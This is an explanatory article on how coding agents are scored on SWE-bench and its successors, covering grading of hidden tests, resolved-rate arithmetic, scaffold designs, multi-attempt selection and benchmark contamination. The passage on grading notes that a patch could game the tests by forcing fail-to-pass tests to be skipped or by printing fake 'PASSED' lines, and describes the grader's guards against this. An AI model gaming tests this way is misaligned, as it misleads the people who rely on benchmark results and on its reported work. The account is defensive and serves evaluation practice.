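# Comparing coding agents by the share of real GitHub issues they resolve

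## How one GitHub issue is graded and a resolved rate computed

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to change software. It reads code, edits files and usually runs commands, with little human help. Researchers and companies rank these agents mostly by their resolved rate, the percentage of a fixed set of real software problems that the agent fixes, as judged by automated tests. The problems come from GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code. The best-known set is SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton University and the University of Chicago released in October 2023.

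When a new agent scores three points above an old one, the gain may come from the agent's design, a newer language model inside it, the conditions of the run, or luck. To tell these apart, readers first need to know exactly what the score measures.

### Issues, patches and tests

A repository is the folder that holds a project's code and the history of every change to it. Each saved state in that history is a commit. An issue is a ticket on the project's GitHub page where someone reports a bug or asks for a feature. To resolve an issue, someone writes a patch, a text file that lists which lines of code to remove and which to add, and proposes it to the project's maintainers in a pull request. If the maintainers approve the change, they merge it into the project.

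Most well-kept projects also have unit tests. A unit test is a short program that runs one small piece of the code on known input and passes or fails depending on the output. The result can also depend on which version of Python or of some library the computer has. A container is an isolated software environment with its own files and libraries, which starts in the same state on any machine. SWE-bench grades every issue in its own container, made with a tool called Docker, to keep results consistent across different computers, according to its *Docker Setup Guide*.

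### One issue from start to finish

Astropy is a Python library for astronomers. One of the file formats it reads is QDP ("Quick and Dandy Plot"). Astropy's *QDP* documentation shows that such a file can open with commands like `READ SERR 3`, which marks a column as having an error value next to it, and that it uses `NO` for missing values. A user complained that Astropy accepted the commands only in capitals, although the original QDP program ignores case and people often type these files by hand. The user attached a two-line file beginning `read serr 1 2` and the error message Astropy gave when it rejected the file.

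*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) includes this issue as a worked example, along with a failed attempt at it by Claude 2, a language model Anthropic released in 2023. The issue is named astropy-14365 in the benchmark, after the pull request that fixed it.

The agent receives the text of the issue and a complete copy of the repository as it stood just before the fix. Jimenez and colleagues included only issue text written before the first commit of the fix, so that later comments could not reveal the solution. The copy contains the project's older tests, which an agent may run if it can run commands. The agent does not see the reference patch, which is the fix that the maintainers merged, or the changes to the test files that came with it.

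The agent submits a patch. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*, a submission has three fields for each issue: the issue's identifier, the name of the model, and the patch as a string of text. Any explanation of the bug that the agent writes does not affect the grade.

The reference patch for astropy-14365 changes two lines of one file. One change makes the pattern that recognises QDP commands ignore case. The other concerns missing values, and in patch notation it looks like this:

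```
- if v == "NO":
+ if v.upper() == "NO":
```

The line marked with a plus sign replaces the line marked with a minus sign, so `no` and `No` now also count as missing values. The user had not mentioned this second problem. *Bug Report Specification Refinement with Trajectory Guidance for Automated Program Repair* (2026) traces the bug to both assumptions that the input is in capitals, and notes that the original report omits details that could have guided an agent to the complete fix.

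Now the grader takes over. This is the program that applies the patch, runs the tests and records pass or fail. In the procedure of Jimenez and colleagues it works as follows:

1. It resets the repository to the commit before the fix, in an environment with the right Python version and libraries, and installs the project.
2. It applies the hidden changes to the test files.
3. It applies the agent's patch on top. If the patch does not fit the file, the grader tries a mechanical repair, trimming unneeded context lines and recalculating the line numbers. If the repaired patch does not fit either, the issue scores zero.
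4. It runs the tests in the files that the hidden changes touch, and reads the result of each test from the log.

Nine tests count for astropy-14365. One, `test_roundtrip[True]`, is a fail-to-pass test, meaning that it fails on the old code and must pass after the fix. It gives the reader lower-case input, including a lower-case `no`. The other eight are pass-to-pass tests, which passed before the fix and must still pass, to catch fixes that break something else. The issue counts as resolved only if all nine pass.

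Claude 2 found the right pattern but rewrote it in lower case. This roughly reversed the bug, since the pattern now matches `read serr` but no longer matches `READ SERR`. The patch failed the fail-to-pass test and also broke existing tests.

A much better patch can get the same zero. Suppose an agent repaired the commands and nothing else. The user's own file would load and the eight pass-to-pass tests would still pass, but the lower-case `no` in `test_roundtrip[True]` would cause an error. Eight tests out of nine would pass, and the issue would go down as a failure. (The tests can also be too lenient, as *SWE-ABS* (2026) demonstrates with a patch for this same issue that passes all of them and still mishandles `No`.)

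SWE-bench's *Harness API* documents the current grading code, which gives each issue one of three statuses. "Full" means that every test on both lists passed. "Partial" means that every pass-to-pass test passed but only some of the fail-to-pass tests did. Any other result is "no". Only "full" adds to the score. The imagined patch that passes eight of nine tests would get a "no", because the test it fails is the only fail-to-pass test.

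A test that is missing from the log counts as failed. A skipped test also counts as failed if it is on the fail-to-pass list, because otherwise a patch could get credit by causing those tests to be skipped. A skipped pass-to-pass test does not count against the patch. The 2023 rule was slightly stricter and counted any result other than a pass as a failure. The grading code also compares the log with the exit status of the test command, because a patch can print its own "PASSED" lines.

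This all-or-nothing rule rejected very few near misses from the models of 2023. In one experiment by Jimenez and colleagues, Claude 2 resolved 110 issues. Another 26 patches passed every fail-to-pass test but broke something else, and 15 kept the old behaviour intact but passed only some of the fail-to-pass tests. By comparison, 907 patches applied cleanly but passed none of the fail-to-pass tests. Stronger systems may well have a different mix of failures.

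### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 issues

SWE-bench uses tests that the repositories' maintainers had already written for their own purposes. Jimenez and colleagues built the benchmark by finding pull requests with usable tests attached.

SWE-bench collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories, including Astropy, the web framework Django and the plotting library matplotlib. It kept a pull request if the maintainers had merged it, it resolved an issue, and it changed a test file, which suggests that its contributor had added a test for the fix. That left 11,407 candidates.

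Jimenez and colleagues then ran the tests twice for each candidate, once without the human fix and once with it. They compared the two logs to make two lists for the grader, one of tests that went from failing to passing and one of tests that passed both times. They removed candidates that had no fail-to-pass test or would not install or run. They also removed candidates whose log from the run without the fix contained errors typical of a missing name. In such cases the tests probably call a function that the human fix introduced, and an agent would have to guess its name.

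After filtering, 2,294 issues remained, spread unevenly across repositories, with 850 from Django and 11 from Flask, a smaller web framework. The median issue has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. The average reference patch adds or removes about 33 lines in a repository of about 438,000 lines. By comparison, astropy-14365 is a small case, with two changed lines and nine tests.

At the launch in October 2023, Claude 2 had the best result, resolving 45 of 2,294 issues (1.96%). A keyword search picked out files that resembled the issue text, a program pasted them into the prompt, and the model had to write the whole patch in one go without running anything, so it was not working as an agent in today's sense.

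Three years later the figure is mainly of historical interest. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training agents, lists 97.0% for Claude Opus 5 on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) announced this subset of 500 issues after human reviewers had checked each one. The two percentages come from different sets of issues, so subtracting one from the other would be a mistake, but no difference between the sets could plausibly explain so large a gap.

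### Model, scaffold, grader and system

The model is a particular version of a trained language model. It takes in text and produces text, but cannot open a file or run a test on its own. The scaffold is the program around the model that gives it tools, manages its context (the text it receives) and controls when it stops. In the 2023 experiments, the scaffold was little more than the keyword search and a prompt template. The grader runs only after the patch is final.

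A system is a model version with its reasoning-effort setting (roughly, how much the model works out before it answers), run in a particular version of a scaffold. A score belongs to the whole system rather than the model alone, because the same model can score differently depending on how it is run. Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the issues when a keyword search chose its files and 4.80% when it received exactly the files that the human fix had edited. The second arrangement is unrealistic, as Jimenez and colleagues say, because an engineer does not know in advance which files need changing, but it still isolates the effect of the surrounding program quite well.

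The word "harness" is confusing because it has two meanings. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* uses it for the grader, the software that sets up containers, applies patches and runs tests. Many people who build agents use it for the scaffold. "We improved the harness" can therefore mean either that the agent got better tools or that the grading changed.

Published tables differ in how much of the system they identify. Rows from Harbor, a framework for running agents on benchmarks, pair a scaffold such as `terminus-2@0bad1ff4` with a model such as `Claude-Sonnet-4-5-20250929`, and the string after the @ sign identifies the exact scaffold version. The table of Zhang and colleagues lists only model names, sometimes with an effort setting. According to the paper's text, the SWE-bench Verified scores for the large commercial and open models come from the testing company Vals AI, while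 those for the smaller models come from the paper's own runs in an adapted SWE-agent scaffold. Strictly speaking, the column therefore compares systems rather than models alone.

SWE-bench has two rankings for its Verified set. The main leaderboard accepts any kind of system, from simple loops to systems that make several attempts and review them. The second, "Bash Only", runs every model in the same minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, for people who mainly want to compare models.

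### The resolved rate

The formula is short:

**resolved rate = 100 × (issues resolved ÷ all issues in the set)**

A system that resolves 375 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified has a resolved rate of 100 × 375 ÷ 500 = 75.0%. Each issue changes the rate by 100 ÷ 500 = 0.2 percentage points, compared with about 0.04 points on the original SWE-bench, which has 2,294 issues.

The denominator of the resolved rate includes issues that never get as far as the tests. The grader's summary counts these separately as empty patches, where there was nothing to run, and errors, where the grader could not produce a result (for example, because the patch did not apply or the container did not start). Suppose a system has 375 issues resolved, 115 unresolved, 6 empty patches and 4 errors. Its resolved rate is 375 of 500, or 75.0%. Dividing by only the 490 issues that went through the tests would give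 76.5%.

SWE-bench's own tools keep such cases in the total. The current code flags likely environment failures for investigation but still counts those issues against the system. Other evaluators sometimes remove troublesome issues from the set beforehand. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports the research institute's own runs on 484 of the 500 issues, so each issue is worth about 0.21 percentage points.

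A percentage point is the unit of difference between two rates. Going from 75% to 78% is a gain of three percentage points, or a net 15 issues out of 500. The relative gain is 4%, since 3 ÷ 75 = 0.04, and the share of unresolved issues falls by 12%, from 25% to 22%. The choice of measure matters most when rates are low. Claude 2's rise from 1.96% to 4.80% is less than three points but a relative gain of about 145%. An announcement of "a 4% improvement" over a system at 75% could mean 78% (15 more issues) or 79% (20 more).

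## The designs being compared: agent loops, fixed pipelines and systems that try several times

Scaffolds differ mostly in whether the model or the programmer decides the next step. In an agent loop, the model chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one. In a fixed pipeline, the programmer sets the order of the steps in advance and the model carries out each one. *PatchPilot* (2025) calls these two approaches agent-based and human-based planning. Either kind of scaffold can also produce several candidate patches for an issue and submit only one. Readers can't tell from the resolved rate whether a system did this.

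Astropy-14365, the issue about lower-case QDP commands, is again a useful example because it is small, but a fix can easily miss the lower-case `no`, which the user never mentioned.

### SWE-agent and its purpose-built commands

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) began with models working in a plain Linux shell, where programmers type text commands. The models of the time did badly. A shell has no simple command for changing a few lines in the middle of a file, and it gives no warning when an edit breaks the code. Printing a long file also fills the model's context with text mostly irrelevant to the issue. Yang and colleagues therefore wrote a small set of commands designed for language models, which they called an agent-computer interface.

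At each step the model writes a short thought and one command. The scaffold runs the command in a container and adds the output to the context, and then the model writes the next command. This pattern is known as ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. On astropy-14365, a run could go like this:

1. The model creates a script that loads a file beginning `read serr 1 2`, and runs it to reproduce the error.
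2. It looks for the QDP reader with `find_file`, which searches file names, or `search_dir`, which searches the text of files. If a search has more than 50 matches, the scaffold withholds them and suggests a narrower query.
3. It calls `open` on the file. The scaffold shows at most 100 lines at a time, with line numbers and a count of the lines above and below.
4. It calls `edit` with a range of lines and the new text. A linter (a program that checks code for syntax errors and similar mistakes) examines the result. If the linter finds a serious error, the scaffold discards the edit and shows the model the error message with the code before and after.
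5. It reruns the script, edits again if necessary, and calls `submit`, which turns all the edits into a patch.

The scaffold keeps the last five outputs in full and collapses each older one into a single line. It stops once an issue has cost $4 and submits any edits made so far.

SWE-agent, using the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, resolved 286 of the 2,294 SWE-bench issues (12.47%) at an average cost of $1.59. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 self-contained bug fixes, it resolved 54 (18.0%) at $1.67. With Claude 3 Opus, SWE-agent resolved 10.46% of the full set and 13.0% of Lite. The best earlier system, which retrieved files and wrote a patch without running anything, had resolved 3.8% of the full set.

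Yang and colleagues report that SWE-agent gained 10.7 percentage points over a plain shell on Lite, resolving 18.0% of issues against 7.33%. The comparison is not quite fair, because SWE-agent's prompt included a demonstration (a worked example of a solved issue) and the shell agent's did not. With a demonstration, the shell agent resolved 11.0%, which cuts the gain to 7.0 points, or 21 issues. If neither agent has a demonstration, the gain is about 9 points. The special commands clearly helped GPT-4 Turbo, but roughly a third of the reported gain depends on which shell agent is the baseline.

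Yang and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system at a time:

| SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite | Resolved rate |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 18.0% |
| No `edit` command | 10.3% |
| `edit` without the linter | 15.0% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Whole file shown instead of 100 lines | 12.7% |
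| Only 30 lines shown | 14.3% |
| All past outputs kept in full | 15.0% |
| No demonstration | 16.3% |

The most surprising result is that showing search matches one by one, as editors for humans often do, was worse than having no search commands at all, because the model tended to step through every match until it ran out of money or context. The smaller differences are less certain. One issue is worth a third of a point on Lite, and six repeats of the standard version ranged from 17.3% to 18.7%. Removing the `edit` command lowered the score by 7.7 points, far more than that spread, but the 1.7-point difference for the demonstration could easily be luck.

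### The same loop with fewer tools, and with more

In July 2025 SWE-agent's developers released mini-SWE-agent, which drops almost all of this machinery, including the special editor, linter and search commands. The project's page, *Mini SWE Agent*, describes an agent class of about 100 lines of Python whose only tool is the Bash shell. On astropy-14365 the model would search with the standard program `grep`, print part of the file, and change it with a one-line substitution or a short Python script.

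The scaffold appends each command and its output to the message history, so researchers reading the log see the same text the model received. It also runs each command in a fresh process, so a change of directory, for example, does not carry over to the next step. This makes the scaffold easier to run at scale and to debug, but the model has to write more in each command.

mini-SWE-agent scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified when SWE-bench announced it, and its project page now reports a score above 74% with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The original SWE-agent resolved 23.2% of the same 500 issues with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. mini-SWE-agent gives the model less help than SWE-agent did, so the newer models very probably account for most of the rise. SWE-agent's developers similarly write that more capable models no longer need many of the special tools. The 2024 ablations used GPT-4 Turbo, which had trouble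 editing files, so they are rather poor evidence about what a current model needs.

OpenHands, formerly OpenDevin, instead gave the model more ways to act. *OpenHands* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform for building many different agents. Its default agent, CodeActAgent, can run Bash commands, execute Python in an interactive session and operate a web browser, all inside a Docker container. The platform keeps a chronological record of every action and result, called the event stream. At each step the agent converts that record into messages, sends them to the model, and parses the response into one action or a signal that the work is finished. On astropy-14365, the model could load the user's file in the Python session, look at the error, and keep the session's variables for the next step.

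OpenHands includes editing tools adapted from SWE-agent and from Aider, another coding assistant. An agent can also delegate part of a task to another agent, such as one specialised in browsing. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) lists an early result on Lite in which CodeAct version 1.8 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 26.7% of issues, at $1.14 per issue.

The name on a leaderboard may not show which version of an agent was tested. *Unified Software Engineering Agent as AI Software Engineer* (2025) tests the general CodeActAgent and notes that the OpenHands entries on the SWE-bench leaderboards seem to come from CodeActSWEAgent, a variant specialised for that benchmark. The leaderboard scores may therefore not apply to the general agent.

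### Agentless, a fixed pipeline

Xia and colleagues asked whether fixing issues required an autonomous agent. They argued that the models of 2024 misused tools, were easily misled by irrelevant output, and could take 30 or 40 turns on one issue, which made it hard to find the turn where a mistake occurred. Their alternative, Agentless, always performs localisation, repair and patch validation in that order, and the model never chooses which tool to use or what to do next.

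Agentless handles localisation, or finding the code to change, in stages that show the model more detail about less of the repository. The model first receives the issue text and a tree of the repository's files and folders, and lists the files most likely to need editing. A separate search compares the issue text with pieces of code using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Agentless combines the two results and keeps three files. It then shows the model only the class and function headers from these files, and the model selects the relevant ones. Finally, it shows the full code of the selected parts, and the model identifies the places to edit. Agentless samples this last answer four times, giving four sets of locations.

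For repair, it prompts the model for ten patches for each set of locations, showing ten lines of code on either side. Each patch pairs a piece of existing code with its replacement, so the model does not have to rewrite a whole file. This produces 40 candidate patches per issue.

The narrowing saves money but can leave out the code that needs fixing. In Xia and colleagues' experiments on Lite, the three files included everything that the reference patch edits for 81.7% of issues. The figure was 58.3% after the skeleton stage and about 49% for each of the four sets of edit locations. A patch can sometimes fix a bug from a different place, so these are not strict upper limits on the score. On astropy-14365, if the model picks out only the code that recognises commands, the line that tests for `NO` may never appear in the repair prompt, and all ten patches made from that prompt would probably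 miss it.

An agent loop may recover from this kind of mistake, because the model can run its script on another input, see a new error and search again. *PatchPilot* criticises Agentless because Agentless cannot revise its diagnosis or its patches when every candidate fails validation. Xia and colleagues found that closed-source agents did better than Agentless on issues that gave no clue about where the bug was, and attributed this to the agents' search tools.

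With the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, Agentless resolved 96 of the 300 Lite issues (32.0%) at an average cost of $0.70 per issue. On SWE-bench Verified it resolved 194 of 500 (38.8%). OpenAI then used it to report the coding results of GPT-4o and its o1 models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses a version of the pipeline for training, with simpler localisation to focus reinforcement learning on writing the repair. A fixed order of steps is convenient for training because each step is a separate, well-defined task for the model.

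### Choosing one patch without the hidden tests

Forty candidate patches are useful only if Agentless can choose a good one. It cannot run the hidden tests, and a new issue usually has no test that triggers the bug. Agentless therefore builds substitutes from the issue text and the repository's existing tests.

Agentless first uses the model to generate 40 versions of a reproduction test, a script that prints "Issue reproduced" if the bug is present and "Issue resolved" if it is gone. It then runs them on the unrepaired code and discards any that fail to reproduce the issue. From the rest, it selects the most common version, ignoring differences in spacing, comments and names.

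It also runs the repository's existing tests and notes which ones pass. A correct fix may legitimately change some old behaviour, so the model removes tests that the fix might invalidate. Those that remain are the regression tests, and they serve to catch patches that break something else. Selection then proceeds as follows:

1. Agentless runs the regression tests on all candidates and keeps those with the fewest failures.
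2. It runs the reproduction test on these and keeps the ones that print "Issue resolved". If none do, it ignores this test.
3. It rewrites the remaining patches in a standard form, so that trivial differences disappear, and submits the most frequent one.

With voting alone, Agentless would have resolved 77 of the 300 Lite issues. Adding regression tests raised this to 81, and adding reproduction tests raised it to 96. For 126 issues (42.0%), at least one candidate would have passed the hidden tests, so Agentless had a passing patch for another 30 issues but did not submit it. The 126 is an upper limit for any method of selecting among those candidates, not a resolved rate. It resembles pass@k, which counts an issue as solved if any of *k* attempts passes.

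The reproduction tests helped even though they were unreliable. Agentless produced one for 213 issues, but only 94 of these tests printed "Issue resolved" when Xia and colleagues applied the reference patch, so more than half would have rejected the maintainers' own fix. Putting the regression tests first and ignoring a reproduction test that every patch fails reduces the effect of these errors.

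Even a correct test can only check for problems its author knew about. A reproduction test for astropy-14365 would most likely copy the user's file, which has lower-case commands and no missing values. A patch that fixed only the commands could then pass every check and win the vote, but still score zero.

SWE-bench's data include a list of pass-to-pass tests for each issue, which a selection program could use to filter candidate patches. SWE-bench's maintainers asked developers not to do this, so Agentless works out its own regression tests. With the official list, it would have resolved 98 issues instead of 96. The difference is small here, but the list contains information that a developer facing a new issue would not have.

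### How one submitted patch can hide many attempts

Agent loops can also make several attempts at an issue, usually by running the whole loop repeatedly from the start, collecting the finished patches, and having a program or a second model pick the single patch to submit for that issue. Researchers call this a form of test-time scaling because it uses more computation when the model is run, without changing the model itself.

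In *SWE-TRACE*, an April 2026 paper from the phone maker vivo, Han, Xie and colleagues compare this method with one that scores individual actions, called guided inference. They first trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with about 30 billion parameters, to resolve issues. In guided inference, another trained model writes a rubric for each issue, describing what a good attempt should look like, for example which files are relevant and what kind of change to expect. At each step, the main model proposes several possible actions. An evaluator scores how promising the attempt would look after each action, and the scaffold drops the weak actions before running any of them.

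The results on SWE-bench Verified were:

| Trained 30B model | Resolved rate | Minutes per issue | Executions per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary attempt | 63.5% | 22.4 | 70 |
| Several full attempts, one selected | 69.9% | 63.8 | 392 |
| Guided inference | 71.2% | 36.5 | 128 |

Guided inference added 7.7 points without changing the main model's parameters. It also took much less time and far fewer executions than running several full attempts. The execution count excludes actions that the model proposed and the evaluator rejected, though producing and scoring those also takes computation. A smaller model with 4 billion parameters gained only 1.8 points, from 38.9% to 40.7%, so the gain varies between models.

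Han and colleagues' main results table lists "mini-SWE-Agent" as the scaffold for both versions of the 30B system, so model size and the scaffold column don't explain the 7.7-point difference between them. Two other systems in the table score higher when they select from several attempts. One rises from 42.2% on ordinary attempts to 59.0% with 16 attempts, and the other from 61.4% to 70.8% with 8. Guided SWE-TRACE is nearly 10 points ahead of the second system's ordinary score, but only 0.4 points ahead of its score with selection.

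Han and colleagues do not say how many runs their results come from. The 63.5% and 69.9% are presumably averages over several runs, since a single run on 500 issues can only give a multiple of 0.2%. It is also unclear which tests the rubric writer sees. The paper states that it works without knowing the answer, but the formula lists "the test suite" among its inputs. This is not a problem if it means only the repository's existing tests, but if it includes the hidden tests, guided inference would have information that an ordinary attempt lacks.

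Making several attempts is legitimate, and a company may be happy to pay for eight if they produce a better patch. But a score obtained by selecting among attempts measures the whole system, including the selector, so its description should include the selector and the number of attempts.

### Why headline scores did not settle the contest between pipelines and loops

In 2024 Agentless looked like a defeat for agent loops. It resolved 32.0% of Lite, where SWE-agent had resolved 18.0%. Later that year the ranking seemed to reverse, when Anthropic's own tool-using agent reached 49.0% on Verified and Agentless had 38.8%. Both comparisons mix a change of design with a change of model, as the figures collected by Xia and colleagues show:

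| System and issue set | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Lite | 18.0% | 18.3% | 23.0% |
| OpenDevin CodeAct 1.8, Lite | – | – | 26.7% |
| Agentless, Lite | – | 32.0% | – |
| SWE-agent, Verified | 22.4% | 23.2% | 33.6% |
| Anthropic's agent, Verified | – | – | 49.0% |
| Agentless, Verified | – | 38.8% | – |

SWE-agent gained 10.4 points on Verified when Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o, slightly more than the 10.2 points between Agentless and Anthropic's agent. The model alone could therefore account for Anthropic's lead. It could also account for less, because a better model may not help a pipeline as much as a loop. A run of Agentless with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have helped settle this, but the table doesn't include one. Anthropic's agent and SWE-agent also may not have used the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since Anthropic's agent used the October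 2024 version and the SWE-agent entry doesn't specify one.

The GPT-4o column allows a better comparison because both systems use the same model. Agentless leads SWE-agent there by 13.7 points on Lite and 15.6 on Verified, so a newer model doesn't fully explain its lead. But SWE-agent is only one agent loop. AutoCodeRover-v2, which gives the model special tools for searching code, resolved 192 issues on Verified with GPT-4o, two fewer than Agentless. MentatBot, a closed-source agent, resolved 114 on Lite, also with GPT-4o, 18 more than Agentless. Agentless's lead over SWE-agent therefore doesn't show that fixed pipelines generally beat agent loops.

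The number of attempts also differed. SWE-agent submitted the result of a single attempt, while Agentless chose from 40 patches per issue. Agentless resolved 96 Lite issues this way, 41 more than SWE-agent's 55. With only four patches per issue, it resolved 80, so the additional patches account for 16 issues of its lead. The other 25 reflect some combination of the localisation method, the reproduction tests and the choice among four patches, but these figures are not enough to tell how much each contributed.

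The costs are also hard to compare. Yang and colleagues report $1.67 per Lite issue for SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo, while Xia and colleagues list $2.51 for SWE-agent with GPT-4, with the same 54 resolved issues. The likely reason is that Yang and colleagues averaged only over resolved issues, and failed attempts tend to take longer. Agentless costs less than either figure, at $0.70, but how much less depends heavily on which figure is used.

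### Three fair comparisons and the bash-only table

Running the same model in different scaffolds lets researchers compare the scaffolds, as with SWE-agent and the shell agent, which both used GPT-4 Turbo and attempted the same 300 issues. The result may not carry over to another model, particularly as Yang and colleagues developed their commands for GPT-4 Turbo. It also applies to the scaffold as a whole. In *Terminal Agents*, a survey of agents that work through a command line, Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) warn that even matched comparisons of systems give limited evidence for crediting a particular component. Researchers need ablations like those for SWE-agent to find out whether the linter or the search commands made the difference.

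To compare models, an evaluator keeps the scaffold the same and changes only the model. In Han and colleagues' table, Qwen3-32B resolves 23.2% of Verified in OpenHands, and SWE-Lego-32B, the same model with further training on software tasks, resolves 52.6% in the same scaffold. If the OpenHands version and settings were also the same, the further training explains the gain. The gain might differ in another scaffold, because a model can suit one set of tools better than another.

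A comparison of complete systems measures which package of model and scaffold resolves more issues, and any component can differ between them. Customers often want to know this, since they use the model and scaffold together. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, treat performance as a property of the pairing, which suits this kind of comparison. Anthropic's 49.0% against Agentless's 38.8% on Verified is good evidence that Anthropic's package did better on that benchmark, but it doesn't support the claim that loops beat pipelines or that Claude 3.5 Sonnet beats GPT-4o.

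SWE-bench's open leaderboard compares complete systems and treats every design on it as a valid way to resolve an issue. But SWE-bench was originally intended mainly to evaluate language models, and a table that mixes such different scaffolds is not very useful for that. SWE-bench therefore added the Bash Only table, which is now the default view for Verified. The open leaderboard remains because a bash-only test would miss any gains from a better scaffold or selector.

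The mini-SWE-agent table is designed to hold the scaffold constant, so SWE-bench makes general fixes to the agent and clarifies its prompt but does not tune it for higher scores. Each entry shows the release that produced it, and results from releases 1.x and 2.x are not necessarily comparable. The older releases extract commands from the model's ordinary text, while the newer ones use tool calling, a structured format in which the model requests an action. The older releases also set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's output, to zero wherever the model allows it, while the newer ones leave it unset. If a model scores higher with 2.x than with 1.x, part of the gain may therefore come from the scaffold.

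## Choosing the set of issues

Agentless beat SWE-agent on both Lite and Verified when the two scaffolds ran GPT-4o. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) later tried both on issues whose fixes usually span several files. Agentless had trouble editing more than one file and scored poorly, so they reported results with SWE-agent. The choice of issues can therefore affect which design scores higher. Some sets may also leave less room for improvement or contain answers that the model saw in training.

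| Set | Issues | Languages | Age of the issues | Leading result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 300 | Python | before October 2023 | 54.3%, average of the top ten (systems from 2023–2025) |
| Verified | 500 | Python | before October 2023 | 97.0% (September 2026) |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public part | 731 | Python, Go, JavaScript, TypeScript | 2025 or earlier | 80.3% (by July 2026) |
| Pro V2 | 642 | same as Pro | same as Pro | 99.4% (October 2026) |
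| Pro V2, Hard split | 51 | same as Pro | same as Pro | 98.0% (October 2026) |
| SWE-rebench, February batch | 57 | Python | February 2026 | 65.3% (early 2026) |

### Lite and Verified

All the issues in Lite and Verified come from SWE-bench's original 12 Python repositories and are now more than three years old.

The main reason to use Lite, which SWE-bench offers as a cheaper evaluation, is that a run takes roughly an eighth of the work of the full set. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) reports that the ten best submissions on the public Lite leaderboard averaged 54.3% as of July 2026. Those submissions are from 2025 or earlier, so the figure is a poor guide to what current systems would score. Lite shares only 93 issues with Verified, so it is a fairly independent check on a Verified result, although both use the same repositories.

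Verified costs more to run, but its issues are better. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 issues to remove those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests, and 500 remained. SWE-bench also publishes which issues each of 134 Verified submissions resolved, so an evaluator can compare a new system with many older ones issue by issue. However, the issues are rather easy. Deng and colleagues count 161 that need changes to only one or two lines, and Epoch AI describes the set as mainly a test of fixing simple bugs in well-known repositories.

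Epoch AI uses 484 issues, and other evaluators also leave some out. According to Epoch's SWE-bench page, GPT-5's score used 477 issues and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's used 489. Suppose a system resolves 358 of 477, or 75.1%. Its rate on all 500 could be anything from 71.6% to 76.2%, depending on how many of the 23 missing issues it would resolve, and that range is wider than a three-point gain.

Only four issues now separate first and third place on Vals AI's SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Claude Opus 5 leads, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro (96.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (96.2%), all run in mini-SWE-agent. Vals AI lists the benchmark as archived.

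### From Verified to Pro, and from Pro to V2

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had created 18 months earlier, and asked other developers to stop too. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI had found faulty tests among the issues that models kept failing, and models that could reproduce fixes from memory. It concluded that further gains would increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark in training, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

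Pro comes from the data company Scale AI. Besides the 731 public issues, it has 276 from companies' private code and 858 that Scale AI keeps private to check whether developers have overfitted to the public ones. No repository contributes more than 100 issues, whereas Django alone supplies 37% of the original SWE-bench. Deng and colleagues left out trivial edits, and the average reference patch changes 107 lines in four files. They also rewrote the issue texts and added lists of requirements, as well as the names of new functions where the tests depend on them. An agent therefore has to make larger changes on Pro than on Verified, but has to guess less about what the user wants.

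Pro relies mostly on legal deterrents to limit contamination. The public repositories have copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage companies from training on the code, though it doesn't prevent them from doing so. OpenAI found contamination on Pro, but less often and in milder forms than on Verified, and no model reproduced a complete reference patch word for word.

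In July OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's public issues are broken, and notes that leading models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The 23.3% may be low partly because of how the models were run, since Deng and colleagues list 41.8% for GPT-5 and 43.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both 2025 models.

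Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, published a revised version in October, having repaired or removed 480 of the 731 issues. They also picked out 51 of the remaining 642 as a Hard split. Their results were:

| Model (effort setting) | Scaffold | V2 | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (xhigh) | Claude Code | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (high) | Claude Code | 99.1% | 92.2% |
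| Kimi K3 (max) | mini-SWE-agent | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | Codex | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| GLM-5.3 (max) | mini-SWE-agent | 95.6% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (xhigh) | Codex | 95.5% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) | mini-SWE-agent | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (xhigh) | Claude Code | 93.2% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (xhigh) | Codex | 92.4% | 86.3% |
| Inkling (xhigh) | mini-SWE-agent | 89.9% | 56.9% |
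| Claude Haiku 5.5 (high) | mini-SWE-agent | 87.2% | 52.9% |

The table compares complete systems, because the scaffold changes along with the model. Readers also cannot measure progress by subtracting an old Pro score from a V2 score, since many of the issues and part of the grading changed between the two versions.

### Other languages and newer issues

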